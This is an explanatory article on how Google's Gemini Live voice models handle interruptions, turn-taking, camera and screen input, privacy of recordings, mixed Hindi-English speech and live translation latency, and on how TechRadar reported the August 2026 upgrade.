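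How well the assistant handles **pauses in mid-thought** depends on how long it waits before replying. If a user stops for one second before "Anna", the default 800 milliseconds is too short, and the assistant responds to an unfinished request. Google recommends 500 to 800 milliseconds. At 100 to 200, the server splits a single sentence into fragments, which the model understands less well without the context. At 2,000 or more, the assistant would probably have waited for Anna's name, but every reply would be delayed by at least two seconds.

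A better system would also take the words into account. A person listening would wait longer after "remind me to call", which is clearly incomplete, than after "remind me to call Anna", which could be finished, and turn detectors are designed to do the same.

Echo cancellation cannot remove **background voices**, such as those from a television, because the phone has no copy of that sound. The software can instead use clues such as how far away and how loud a voice is, and whether it matches the user's. Fortin and Schaeff promised that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live would handle background voices better, but did not explain how. Gemini Live users can also mute the microphone during a conversation, which Google's *Gemini Drops* describes as a way to filter out interruptions.

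**A second person** makes interruptions harder still to handle, because the user's voice sounds the same whether the user is addressing the assistant or a housemate. The software has to judge from the words and the situation. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026), which describes a voice model for empathetic agents, gives the example of a user who says "Hey Grandma" while the assistant is talking. The name makes that case fairly easy, but "Can you turn that down?" could be meant for either listener.

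*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan et al., 2026) compared some of these skills in 14 speech models. The median model stayed silent 94.0% of the time when the user had not finished their turn, for example during a pause, and ignored irrelevant speech 75.4% of the time. Both tasks require silence, so the difference probably comes from also having to judge, in the second task, whom the speech is for.

### Stopping too readily or talking over the user

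If the interruption detector is too sensitive, the assistant stops for coughs and backchannels such as "mm-hm". Making it less sensitive means the assistant sometimes keeps talking when the user wants it to stop, so no setting removes both kinds of mistake.

Whether the assistant should stop talking when it hears a sound depends on how likely the sound is to be a real interruption and how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the sound is a real interruption, S how bad it is to stop needlessly, and T how bad it is to talk over the user. Stopping is better on average when pT > (1 − p)S, or equivalently when p > S/(S + T). If talking over the user is three times as bad as stopping needlessly, the assistant should stop whenever p is above 25%. Many of its stops will then be mistakes, even with the right threshold.

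The software can improve its estimate of p by listening longer. "Mm" might turn into "mm-hm" or "mm, no, that's wrong", and another half-second would usually settle it. But if the user wants to interrupt, the assistant will have talked over them for that half-second. Researchers measure this delay as stop latency, which *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) defines as the time from the user's interruption to when the model stops speaking.

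The open models that Dong and colleagues tested show a trade-off between stopping quickly when interrupted and continuing to talk when they should. Moshi, a model from 2024, was the quickest to stop for an interruption, after 0.96 seconds, but it kept talking in only 46.8% of the cases where it should have. Raon-SpeechChat, from 2026, kept talking in 91.9% of those cases but took 5.20 seconds to stop. A model can still do reasonably well at both. Freeze-Omni stopped after 1.80 seconds and correctly kept talking 82.4% of the time.

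An assistant can also make mistaken stops less disruptive. It could lower its volume or pause as soon as it detects a sound, listen a little longer, and then either resume or cancel the reply. A backchannel would then cause only a short gap. The Live API's default process makes mistaken stops more disruptive because the server discards the unfinished reply as soon as it detects an interruption. Combined with the high default sensitivity, this makes Google's standard settings lean towards stopping too readily rather than talking over the user.

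### Full-duplex models

So far, a separate detector has determined whose turn it is to speak, and the model has replied when its turn came. A full-duplex model can listen while it speaks, so it can decide for itself whether to keep speaking.

Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, was an important early example. It handles two streams of sound at once, the user's voice and its own. About every 80 milliseconds, it takes in a slice of the user's speech and produces a slice of its own, which may be silence. If the user says "make it vegan" during the recipe, the model receives those words while it is speaking and can respond by going silent, without needing a separate signal that an interruption has begun.

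This design also removes the fixed wait at the end of a turn. *Context Spanning* (2026), which links a full-duplex model to a larger language model, lists a delay of 265 milliseconds when Moshi takes its turn. A system that waits for 800 milliseconds of silence cannot respond that quickly.

Newer models often add explicit controls. Dong and colleagues describe BayLing-Duplex, which generates one kind of token to stay silent and another to speak, and Lychee-FD, which has a separate component for starting and stopping. Raon-SpeechChat has a special token for backchannels, so it can say "mm-hm" without taking over the conversation. It produced suitable backchannels in 31.0% of cases, while no other model in the comparison exceeded 6.2%. But *Context Spanning* found that a model trained to produce more backchannels also took the user's turn more often.

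A full-duplex model, which listens while it speaks, can still respond wrongly to what it hears. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) presents one that was better than its open rivals at ignoring side conversations and background speech, but it responded to real interruptions less often than Moshi and Freeze-Omni. After a backchannel (a brief acknowledgement such as "uh-huh"), it resumed what it was saying 24% of the time, compared with 80% for Freeze-Omni. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes another open full-duplex model, which reacted to interruptions faster than the old Gemini Live 2.0 and handled backchannels equally well.

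Sometimes an assistant should keep talking after an interruption but change what it says. A user who says "yeah, I know that part" may want it to get to the point. Dong and colleagues included such cases. Models usually kept talking, as they should, but only 4.5% of the replies that continued became suitably shorter when the user wanted that, and 5.7% became simpler.

### Are Google's live models full-duplex?

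AI Engineer, which organises conferences for software developers, described Gemini 3.1 Flash Live as a model for full-duplex conversation in its summary of an April 2026 talk by Schaeff of Google DeepMind. Dong and colleagues also describe it that way.

"Full-duplex" can describe either a connection or a model. The Live API's connection is full-duplex because sound can travel in both directions at once, but that does not mean the model processes the user's speech while generating its own, as Moshi does. Google's documentation describes features of a turn-based system: a detector listens for speech, the server cancels the reply, and the system waits for silence before the next one. The guide describes the same process for Gemini 3.8 Live.

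One developer's experiment supports the turn-based reading, at least for the March model. *Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, compares two situations. When the user started to speak during a reply, Gemini stopped in about 0.2 seconds. When the user was already speaking as the reply began, Gemini never stopped and generated 23.5 seconds of speech over the user, even though the server transcribed the user's words throughout. Gemini apparently reacted only to the start of speech, which in the second situation came before there was a reply to interrupt. A model that continuously evaluated the user's speech should have had another chance to stop. A Google representative replied that they were looking into the problem.

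A test of backchannels, the short sounds listeners make while someone else speaks, also suggests that Gemini Live is turn-based. In *Instruct-FD* (2026), researchers told Gemini Live to make these sounds while the user spoke. It did so when the user paused to check that it was listening, but not between the clauses of a longer story. A turn-based system would have this difficulty because it can respond only when the user gives it a turn, as a check-in does. Poor instruction-following could also explain the result.

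Google DeepMind promises better timing in Gemini 3.8 Live but does not explain whether the improvement comes from the live model, the detector or both. Google has also not published the detector's design or said whether the live model can override it.

Google Cloud now documents a signal that shows whether the server is detecting speech. The developer who reported the problem with the March model had asked for something like it. An app can use the signal to stop playback when the user is already talking, even if the server never reports an interruption.

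## How does a voice assistant use what a camera or screen shows?

When a user shares a camera or screen with a voice assistant, the app takes still pictures, usually one a second, and sends them to the live model along with the microphone audio. The model converts both into tokens, which it uses to work out a reply. It never receives continuous video, so it can miss things a person watching the same scene would notice.

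### From the camera to the model

With the Live API, the developer's app captures individual frames, compresses each one as an ordinary image file and sends it over the same connection as the audio. Google accepts at most one frame per second. Google's *Send audio and video streams* recommends images of 768 by 768 pixels, or about 0.6 megapixels, far less than a phone camera can record. Screen sharing works the same way, with images of the screen.

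According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models use 70 tokens for each video frame by default and 280 at the high setting. Google considers 70 enough to describe most scenes and actions, and recommends 280 only for dense text or small details. An uploaded photo gets 1,120 tokens by default, 16 times as many as a video frame, so a photo may work better than the live camera for a hard-to-read label.

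Google's documents disagree about the number of tokens. Google's *Manage sessions for the Live API* gives 258 tokens per second for video, but its sample code uses a Gemini 2.5 model, so the figure probably comes from that generation. In *Gemini Live 2.5 token counting*, a developer's app recorded the same 258 tokens per second with an older model. (Google's bill was for almost ten times as many tokens as the developer expected.)

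For newer models, GDELT Project's *Gemini 3 Flash* supports the lower count. A 30-minute news broadcast took 191,478 tokens at low resolution, which also allows 70 tokens per frame, and 559,560 at high resolution. The difference is about 204 tokens per second of video, close to the 210 that Google's figures predict. The broadcast was an uploaded recording, but Google's Live API guide refers developers to the same figures.

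### What does a five-minute camera session use?

Pictures and sound share the model's context, the 128,000 tokens it can work with at once. Audio uses 25 tokens per second, and each video frame uses 70 at the default setting. If the app sends one frame per second, five minutes of input takes 300 × (70 + 25) = 28,500 tokens.

| Tokens per frame | Video, 5 minutes | Audio, 5 minutes | Total | Share of the context | Time to fill the context |
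|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (default) | 21,000 | 7,500 | 28,500 | 22% | 22 minutes |
| 280 (high) | 84,000 | 7,500 | 91,500 | 71% | 7 minutes |
| 258 (older figure) | 77,400 | 7,500 | 84,900 | 66% | 7.5 minutes |

The assistant's own speech also counts. If it talks for two of the five minutes, that adds about 3,000 tokens.

By default, though, the Live API would end this session after two minutes, the limit for audio and video together. Google's *Start and manage live sessions* attributes the limit to tokens, but two minutes uses only 11,400 tokens at the default setting and about 34,000 at the older figure. The limit may be left over from models with smaller context windows.

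Developers can remove the limit by turning on compression, which discards or summarises the oldest parts of the conversation. By default, compression starts when the context is 80% full and cuts it to half that size. At 70 tokens per frame, this first happens after about 18 minutes and leaves roughly the last nine minutes intact. At 280 tokens per frame, it first happens after less than six minutes and leaves less than three minutes intact.

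Each connection also lasts only about ten minutes, according to Google's *Session management with Live API*, so the app has to reconnect and restore the session. An app can do all this in the background, and the user may notice only that the assistant no longer remembers something the camera showed earlier.

### Finding the right screw

Suppose a user assembling a bookcase has two kinds of screw, 40 and 50 millimetres long, and the manual calls for the longer one. The user points the phone at the table and asks Gemini Live which screw to use.

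Whether the assistant can make out **small details** depends on how close the phone is. If the picture covers 60 centimetres of table, each millimetre spans about 1.3 pixels. The screws are then 51 and 64 pixels long, which might be enough to tell them apart, but a part number printed 3 millimetres high on the bag is only 4 pixels tall, too small to read. If the user moves the phone closer, so that the picture covers 15 centimetres, the number is 15 pixels tall and the screws are 205 and 256 pixels long.

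The model also has to represent the whole picture in 70 tokens. Each token covers 8,400 pixels on average, equal to a square about 92 pixels wide, and both screws in the first picture are shorter than that. The high setting uses four times as many tokens for the same picture, but it can't add detail the picture lacks, so the part number would still be 4 pixels tall.

Even a sharp picture does not directly show how long a screw is, because a short screw near the camera can look the same as a long one further away. The user can help by laying the screws side by side or next to a ruler.

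In May 2025, an early user, SeasonKing (2025), described in *Wo! Google Gemini live is getting close* panning a phone quickly around a room and asking whether Gemini Live could see an earbuds case. The assistant prompted the user to show it parts of the room, and found the case only when the phone was pointed straight at it from close up. Newer models may do better, but a two-second pan still gives them only two or three pictures, which may be blurred.

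Brief events can fall between frames. At one frame per second, the probability that an event shorter than a second appears in a frame equals its length in seconds. If a screw rolls across the view and off the table in 0.3 seconds, there is a 70% chance that no frame shows it rolling. The model then has one picture with the screw on the table and another without it, and neither shows where it went.

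Movement is also hard to judge from pictures taken a second apart. A cross-head screw looks the same after every quarter-turn, so the model may not be able to tell whether the user is tightening or loosening it.

The assistant has to match words such as "this one" to the right picture. In the following example, the user holds up a short screw, asks about it and then picks up a long one. The server waits 800 milliseconds, its default, before deciding that the user has finished speaking.

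| Time | What happens | What the new frame shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 seconds | The user is holding up the short screw | The short screw |
| 1.2–1.7 seconds | The user asks, "Is it this one?" | No new frame |
| 2.0 seconds | The user has put the screw down | An empty hand |
| 2.5 seconds | The server treats the question as finished | No new frame |
| 3.0 seconds | The user is holding up the long screw | The long screw |

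The only frame that shows the short screw in the user's hand comes from before the question. The latest frame shows an empty hand, so the model can't rely on it to identify the screw. Even if the model correctly answers "No" about the short screw, the user may by then be holding the long screw, which is the right one, and put it back.

The model may also receive the words and pictures out of order. Google's guide describes real-time input as optimized for responsiveness "at the expense of deterministic ordering". The user can avoid most of these problems by holding the screw still until the assistant answers, or by asking about "the shorter one" instead of "this one".

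A shared screen is easier in some ways, because it often stays the same until the user taps something, and the pictures are not blurred. Small text can still be a problem. If an app shrinks a phone screen from 2,400 pixels tall to 768, letters are about a third of their original height.

### Answering, highlighting and speaking up

In the bookcase example, the assistant uses the user's question to determine when to speak and what to look for. Google has since added features that require the assistant to do more.

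With visual guidance, which Google introduced in August 2025, Gemini Live can highlight an object in the camera view on the phone's screen. For example, it could mark a long screw instead of describing it as "the second from the left". To do this, the assistant has to identify the screw and locate it in the image. If the phone moves after the app captures the frame, the highlight could land on the wrong screw unless software on the phone tracks the object.

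A highlight is of little use to someone who cannot see the screen, so Guided Vision, a feature for blind and low-vision users, gives spoken help instead. *Google’s Guided Vision turns Gemini Live into a real-world visual guide* (McNeal, 2026) previewed the feature on 1 September, with uses such as reading fine print and ordering from a menu. Google launched it on Android phones a month later.

According to *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026), Guided Vision describes the surroundings and can ask the user to pan right, tilt down or step back when it needs a better view. This directly addresses SeasonKing's difficulty. One suggested use is finding a dropped earbud.

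Keverenge warns users not to rely on Guided Vision to navigate or detect obstacles, or to replace a white cane, because it can make mistakes. The one-second gap between frames is another reason for caution. A person walking at a typical 1.4 metres per second covers 1.4 metres in that time, and goes further before hearing a warning.

With proactive video, the assistant can speak without being asked a question. Li and Crew announced the feature with Google's December 2026 model in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026). TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026) explains that the model follows what the camera or screen shows and comments when something changes. For example, if the user started to put the short screw into the bookcase, the assistant could warn them before they tightened it.

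Developers can turn on proactive video in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out models, and use a preview of it in the Live API. TestingCatalog reports that Gemini 4 Live is also rolling out in Gemini Live, but mentions proactive video only for the developer tools, so ordinary users of the app may not have it yet.

Proactive video lets a model start speaking, whereas proactive audio lets it stay silent. With video, the model therefore has to judge which changes are worth mentioning. At one frame per second, a five-minute session gives it 300 chances to speak. If it spoke needlessly after just 1% of frames, the user would hear three unnecessary remarks. A model that spoke less often would make fewer of these remarks, but it might also fail to mention that the user had chosen the wrong screw.

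### The Aira pilot

Aira, which connects blind and low-vision people with human interpreters over video, is testing a prototype that uses proactive video. Google DeepMind says in a post reproduced by TestingCatalog that Aira is piloting the feature "alongside human interpreters". Aira also worked with Google on Guided Vision, which more than 1,000 members of its tester network helped develop.

Google's partnership with Aira is older than both features. Danielsen (2025) reported in *Google and Aira Launch AI Visual Interpreter Pilot Project* that the companies announced it at Google's 2025 developer conference, and that it would combine Aira's real-world data and experience with Google DeepMind's AI.

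Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* describes an earlier prototype that reacted to changes, such as a moving camera view, by saying what the camera showed. Google had therefore been working on unprompted descriptions well before it offered proactive video to developers.

Aira's *Introducing Project Astra* invited users to ask the earlier prototype everyday questions, such as where the cat was in a room or whether a carton of milk had expired. The second question requires the model to read a small printed date, and a blind user may have no easy way to check the answer. Google DeepMind had professionals oversee the tests live so they could catch mistakes.

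Aira does not present the AI as a substitute for its interpreters. Its chief executive, Troy Otillio, discussed the ethics of proactive AI in Double Tap's *Inside Aira’s AI Future with Google DeepMind* and explained why humans would remain central to the service. Human oversight makes a pilot safer, but good results under supervision would not show how well the assistant works for someone using it alone.

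### What was new about "live visuals" in August 2026?

TechRadar wrote in the summary at the top of its August report that the new model "can also process live visuals", as if this were a new ability, but wrote in the article itself that the model would be "better at" processing them.

Only the second description is accurate, because Gemini Live users could already share their camera and screen, as TechRadar had reported in *Gemini can now see your screen and judge your tabs*. In March 2026, Fortin and Schaeff described the outgoing model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, as suitable for "real-time voice and vision agents".

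So the phrase added a promise of better quality but no detail about what would improve. Google DeepMind is similarly vague when it says Gemini 3.8 Live uses visual input to understand the context of a conversation more deeply. Google's guide limits both the March and September models to one frame per second, so the newer model doesn't get a more continuous view through the Live API. Any improvement has to come from how well it interprets the frames.

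### What does Google do with the video?

A camera session can record much more than the user asks about. When someone uses the camera to look for a screw, it might also capture a letter on the table or another person in the room. A shared screen might show a private message.

Google's Gemini privacy notice (2026), updated on 26 October, states that the Gemini Live recordings it collects include audio, video and shared screens. If the Keep Activity setting is on, Google saves these recordings in the user's Gemini Apps Activity, where icons show which conversations include pictures from the camera or screen.

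A separate setting controls whether Google can use the recordings to improve its services. It is off by default, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. If a user turns it on, Google can use the audio, videos and shared screens to train AI models, and human reviewers see some of them. According to the wording ConductAtlas reproduces, the permission also covers recordings Google has already saved. Google does not connect the recordings it sends to service providers with the user's account, but a face or an address in the picture could still identify someone.

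Terms.Law, a legal information website, reports that Google keeps chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Its summary refers to chats in general, so it is not entirely clear whether the same period applies to video from Gemini Live.

Gemini's temporary chats, which are for conversations users do not want to keep, did not work with Gemini Live in September 2026. That month, Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026) reported in *Google could be working on an incognito upgrade for Gemini Live* that they had found an unreleased "Ephemeral Video Mode" in the code of Google's Android app. The name suggests that Google would not keep the video after the session, but the code they found did not show how the mode would work.

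## How does a voice assistant deal with several languages?

The Verge described one promised improvement in Gemini 3.5 Live as better "language recognition". That could mean holding a conversation with a user who changes language, translating for people who don't share a language, or transcribing speech that mixes languages. Google has a different model for each task.

| Task | What the software has to detect | What it produces | Google's model |
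|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | What the user wants, in whatever language, and when the user has finished | An answer, in a language that suits the user | Gemini 3.8 Live, then Gemini 4 Live from December |
| Live translation | What the speaker means, and whether the speech is already in the listener's language | The same message in the listener's language | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, then Gemini 4 Live Translate from December |
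| Transcription | Which words the speaker used, and in which language | Text in the speaker's own languages | Gemini 3.5 Transcribe |

If someone asks in Hindi what the weather is like in Delhi, a conversational model gives the forecast. A translation model set to English outputs "What's the weather like in Delhi?", and a transcription model writes out the Hindi question.

Google's *Live translation with Gemini Live API* contrasts the first two. A conversational model takes turns, relies on pauses and can use other software. The translation model works continuously, accepts only sound and cannot follow instructions, so a traveller can't show it a menu or ask it to explain a word. Google also calls its conversational models "turn-based", which is further evidence that they are not full-duplex.

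Gemini Live could already handle conversations in mixed languages before August 2026. Android Authority's *Gemini Live's latest update makes it a true polyglot* (March 2025) reported that users could combine any of more than 45 languages without changing their settings. The site had found the earlier two-language setting "a bit buggy". Google Cloud now credits Gemini 3.8 Live with "seamless multilingual switching", but it uses the same phrase for the older Gemini 2.5 model, so the phrase isn't evidence that switching has improved.

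Google's documentation also gives different numbers of languages. The Live API guide lists 99, while Google Cloud lists 24. The smaller number probably comes from an older list. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, also lists 24, alongside sample code for a Gemini 2.5 model. One entry in Firebase's list combines Indian English and Hindi, which many people in India use in the same sentence.

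### Why is mixed speech hard?

Many speech recognisers need a language label before they start, because the label determines which words they match the speech against. The user can choose it in a menu, or the software can guess it from the first moments of speech. Either method works until the speaker switches languages, after which the label is wrong.

Some developers allow two language labels instead of one. AssemblyAI, which sells transcription software, lets customers manually set up to two languages on an older model, but one must be English. That covers Hindi mixed with English but not Hindi mixed with Tamil. The company's newer model follows speakers who change language mid-sentence.

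Labelling each word separately would not solve the problem either, because **some words fit both languages**. The Hindi word "kam", meaning "less", sounds much like the English "come". Hindi speakers also use borrowed words such as "meeting" every day, and the choice to label them English or Hindi is arbitrary. Closely related languages overlap even more. "Casa" means "house" in both Spanish and Portuguese, and Google says its translation model can confuse these two languages.

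**Accents** make it even harder to tell which language a word belongs to. A Hindi speaker may pronounce an English word with Hindi sounds, especially in the middle of a Hindi sentence, so the software may mistake it for an unfamiliar Hindi word.

**Names** can turn up in any language. "Priya" is as likely to appear in an English sentence as in a Hindi one, and many place names are also ordinary words. This may be why Gemini Live mistook Barlow's Spanish words for the names of American towns in 2025.

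Language can affect when the assistant replies, because a turn detector may not support the user's language. LiveKit's turn detector, for example, does not support Kannada.

### A request in Hindi and English

A user might tell an assistant, "Kal do baje Priya ko call karne ka reminder set kar do," which means "Set a reminder to call Priya at two tomorrow." Three of the twelve words ("call", "reminder" and "set") are English, and the day and time are in Hindi.

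The table compares a cascade set to English with a native audio model that understands the request. The mistakes in the transcript are invented but typical of software that has only English words to choose from.

| Part of the request | Cascade set to English | Native audio model |
|---|---|---|
| "Kal" (tomorrow) | Writes "call" | Recognises the Hindi word |
| "do baje" (two o'clock) | Writes "the budgie" | Recognises the time |
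| "Priya", "call", "reminder", "set" | Writes them correctly | Recognises them |
| Action | Creates a reminder to call Priya, but has no day or time for it | Creates a reminder for two o'clock tomorrow |
| Reply | English | Hindi, English or a mixture |

The cascade's language model might work out that the user wants a reminder and ask when. But it can't recover "two o'clock tomorrow" from "call the budgie", because the recogniser passed on only the text.

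The same cascade would do better if the user had set it to Hindi. "Call" and "reminder" are so common in Hindi conversation that a Hindi recogniser may well have them in its vocabulary. It would be more likely to fail if the user continued in English with "and send her the slides from Tuesday's workshop".

The native audio model can interpret the sentence without first choosing a single language. It can also use the context to tell that "kal", which can mean "tomorrow" or "yesterday", means "tomorrow" here, because reminders are set for the future. The request ends with another "do", which here makes the verb a polite instruction rather than meaning "two".

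A native audio model can still mishear the time, and there may be no separate transcription step where a developer could find the mistake.

### Which language should the reply be in?

When a user mixes Hindi and English in a request, the assistant could reasonably reply in Hindi, in English or in the same mixture. Even if most of the words are Hindi, the user might have the phone set to English or be speaking Hindi only out of habit.

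According to Google's guide, native audio models choose the language themselves, and developers cannot set it with a language code. They can only influence it with written instructions. Firebase suggests one instruction that tells the model to reply in whatever non-English language it detects, and another that names a single language for every reply. Both contain the words "respond unmistakably", and the second is entirely in capitals, which suggests that the older model did not always comply.

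The first instruction does not determine which language to reply in when a request contains two, as the reminder request does. The second does, but it would annoy a bilingual family in which one person prefers Hindi and another English. An assistant could follow whichever language the user has spoken most in the conversation, but it would be slow to notice when someone else picked up the phone.

### Counting mistakes in mixed speech

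For transcription, the software has to keep each word in the language it was spoken in. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe does this without a language setting, according to Google's *Audio transcription*, though developers can give it hints about which languages to expect.

The word error rate can be misleading here. Hindi and English use different scripts, and a transcriber may write "reminder" in Latin letters or as रिमाइंडर. Suppose the correct transcript of the request has its three English words in Latin letters, but the software writes them in Hindi script. A simple count gives 3 errors in 12 words, or 25%, although every word is right. If the software instead writes "nau" (nine) for "do" (two), the rate is only 8%, but the reminder goes off seven hours late. Testers can avoid the script problem by accepting both spellings, but serious mistakes can still produce a low error rate because the measure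 counts every word equally.

An average error rate can also hide poor results on mixed speech. Melendo Casado and Leonhard reported an average of 4.0% for Transcribe on live speech. Suppose that 5% of the words in such a test came from mixed speech, and that the software got 20% of those wrong. The average would still be 4.0% if the error rate on everything else was about 3.2%. A bilingual user would then have to correct one in every five words of mixed speech, rather than the one in 25 they would expect from the published figure.

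### Translating while someone is still talking

Google released Gemini 3.5 Live Translate on 9 June 2026. It had been testing live translation through headphones in the Google Translate app since December 2025, as Xu and Sainath announced. Google contrasts the new model with turn-by-turn systems, which wait for the speaker to finish, so a one-minute story takes about two minutes to tell. The new model translates while the speaker is still talking and stays "just a few seconds behind".

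The model detects more than 70 languages and imitates the speaker's intonation, pace and pitch. Google put it in the Translate app for Android and iPhone, where people could listen through any headphones. Some Android users could also hold the phone to an ear, as in a normal call. Google Meet, the company's video-call service, had offered five languages and translated only to and from English. Google promised that the new model would allow more than 2,000 language combinations in one meeting. The taxi company Grab was testing the model for calls between drivers and travellers.

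A live translator has to choose between starting early and waiting for more of the sentence. The choice is especially hard when the two languages order words differently. In Hindi, the verb usually comes last. "Kal main Priya ko gaadi nahin doonga" means "Tomorrow I won't give Priya the car", but its words come in the order "tomorrow I Priya to car not will-give".

Suppose the speaker takes half a second over each word. After 2.5 seconds, the translator has "tomorrow", "I", "Priya" and "car". It could guess that the speaker will lend Priya the car and say that aloud. Half a second later, the speaker says "nahin" ("not"). By then the listener has heard the opposite of what the speaker meant, and the translator can't quietly correct speech the way software can correct a caption.

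A more careful translator would say "Tomorrow I" early and then wait for the verb:

| Hindi word | Speaker finishes it at | English word | Translator starts it at | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kal | 0.5 seconds | Tomorrow | 1.5 seconds | 1.0 second |
| main | 1.0 second | I | 2.0 seconds | 1.0 second |
| nahin | 3.0 seconds | won't | 4.0 seconds | 1.0 second |
| doonga | 3.5 seconds | give | 4.5 seconds | 1.0 second |
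| Priya | 1.5 seconds | Priya | 5.0 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| gaadi | 2.5 seconds | the car | 5.5 seconds | 3.0 seconds |

Google measures both kinds of delay. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) defines initial latency as the time from the start of the original speech to the start of the translation, which is 1.5 seconds here. Word-level latency is the average of the delays in the last column:

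(1/n) × Σ (start of translated word − end of original word)

In this example it is 10.5 / 6 = 1.75 seconds. Because of the early start, the listener hears an awkward pause after "Tomorrow I" and can tell very little from those two words about what the speaker wants to say.

### What happens when the speaker changes language?

Developers choose one language for the model to translate into, with English as the default. A second setting controls what happens when someone already speaks that language. The model stays silent by default, but developers can have it repeat what the person said.

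An app therefore seems to need two translation sessions for a two-way conversation. If one person speaks Hindi and the other English, one session translates into English and ignores the English speaker, while the other does the reverse.

This arrangement works less well when speakers mix languages. If the Hindi speaker says a whole sentence in English, the session that translates into English goes quiet by default. A listener who can hear the speaker directly still gets the sentence, but someone listening only to the translation would miss it. The session can repeat the English speech instead, though Google warns that background noise can then distort the sound. The guide does not cover how the model handles a single English word in a Hindi sentence, such as "call" in the reminder request.

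Google DeepMind advertises on its product page that the model translates several languages in one session without changing settings, but the model card lists non-native accents, similar languages and rapid switches as difficulties for language detection. The card that Google DeepMind published on 26 August, the day of TechRadar's report, has the same list but no longer includes the June version's statement that the translated voice may change gender.

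According to Google's guide, these detection problems should affect only the transcript of the original speech, not the translation. That is plausible because a native audio model can translate a sentence correctly even if the software labels its language wrongly. But the guide states this as an expectation, without a test result, and neither model card repeats it.

### The live translation switch in Gemini Live

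On 1 September 2026, six days after TechRadar's report, *Gemini Live's latest upgrade makes talking across languages easier* (Keverenge, 2026) described a new option called "Turn on live translation", just below the list of voices in Gemini Live's voice settings on Android. Google was introducing it gradually, and some phones had the redesigned screen but not yet the option.

Android Authority tried the option by setting Gemini to detect Hindi and translate it into English. Translated captions appeared during the conversation. Keverenge thought the option could make Gemini Live considerably more useful to people who speak different languages.

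The trial shows that the feature worked at least once. Keverenge gives no error rate or delay and does not mention any attempt to mix the two languages. Choosing Hindi in advance also made the task easier, since the software did not have to identify the language.

It is unclear which model the switch uses. Gemini 3.5 Live Translate is the obvious candidate, because Google built it for this job and had already put it in the Translate app. But a conversational model can also translate when asked, and Google did not include Gemini Live among the products that would get the translation model in June. Whichever model it uses, the switch adds translation between people, which is not evidence that Gemini Live became better at conversing with one person who mixes languages.

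### Gemini 4 Live Translate

Google replaced the translation model on 2 December 2026. McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*, reported the main claim, that translation starts in nearly half the time, after less than two seconds instead of more than three. (The 0.39-second delay in the same announcement belongs to Gemini 4 Live, the conversational model.)

Google's own test gives a more mixed picture. GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) took these figures from Google DeepMind's evaluation, which used 1,500 speech segments in 12 language pairs:

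| Measure | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Gemini 4 Live Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial latency | 3.20 seconds | 1.83 seconds |
| Word-level latency | 4.00 seconds | 4.81 seconds |
| Translation quality, out of 1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The new model starts translating 43% sooner, but the average word arrives 20% later. Both can be true because a model can say a safe first word or two quickly, such as "Tomorrow I", and then wait longer for the rest of the sentence.

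Waiting longer may also partly explain the better quality score. GeekRadar reports that Google found improvements for languages with very different word orders, such as English and Hindi, where extra context should help most. But Gemini 4 Live Translate is a new model and may simply translate better, and the figures don't show how much each factor contributed. The score comes from software that finds and classifies translation errors, and 0.64 does not mean 64% of the words were correct.

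For someone listening to a guided tour, the better translation matters more than the extra 0.8 seconds of lag. In a conversation, the lag affects both the question and the answer. If the last words of a question are delayed about as long as the average word, the other person hears them nearly five seconds after the speaker stops. The answer is delayed by about as much, so each exchange includes almost ten seconds of lag, about 1.6 seconds more than with the old model. The faster start is still useful because it shows both people early on that the app is working.

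The test covered only 12 of the more than 2,000 language pairs Google advertises, and it ran through the Live API instead of on a phone in a noisy street. TestingCatalog adds that, among the streaming models Google compared, the model started fastest and sounded most like the original speaker.

Google also added echo reduction for translations played through a loudspeaker. Without it, the microphone can pick up the translated speech, and the model may translate its own words again. This is the same problem that makes an assistant interrupt itself.

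The new translation model is available to developers and in the Translate app, and Google is also bringing it to smart glasses and to Meet for Google AI subscribers. McNeal lists the Gemini app for Gemini 4 Live but not for the translation model, so people who use the translation switch in Gemini Live may not have the new model.

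## What did reviewers say, and what had they tried?

TechRadar's Barlow praised the August upgrade highly, but he had almost certainly not used the new model. People who described their own use of Gemini Live disagreed about how good it was, and they were using it before Gemini 3.8 Live came out.

### TechRadar's verdict

According to TechRadar's headline on 26 August, Google had just fixed one of the most annoying things about talking to AI. The line beneath it was "Google just made Gemini Live feel much more human". A reader could easily assume that both claims came from someone who had talked to the new model.

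The article is more careful. TechRadar labelled it as news, and Barlow attributed the claim of a "major improvement" to Google with the words "which it says". He wrote that the model "will be better" at handling interruptions, live visuals and mixed languages. He also reported that Google had already upgraded Gemini Live, but Google told The Verge that it was not launching Gemini 3.5 Live yet. If Google was right, he could not have tried the model in the ordinary app. Google might have given him early access, but then he would have had little reason to write "will be better".

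Barlow's attribution to Google got lost as the story spread. In Taiwan the next morning, 何 cited TechRadar for the statement that the model stayed coherent when interrupted, as naturally as in a conversation with a person, which made Google's promise look like TechRadar's finding.

Barlow knew the existing Gemini Live well. In an earlier article, *Gemini Live is the best AI feature I've seen so far*, he called it the best use of AI he had seen from Google and wrote that he could say goodbye to Google Assistant, though he warned that it could still get facts wrong. He was therefore drawing on experience in August when he described Gemini Live as one of the best things about using Gemini on a phone. His verdict after trying the February 2025 update was much less enthusiastic than the August headline.

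TechRadar's headline also begins with the same words as Humphrey's from March, "Google just fixed". Both journalists wrote on the day of an announcement, before anyone outside Google had much time to check whether the problem was gone.

### Who first criticised the product names?

何 added that unnamed "foreign media" had criticized Gemini for giving its features separate names, such as Spark and Daily Brief, and separate icons, because users may have to work out which tool they need before asking for help.

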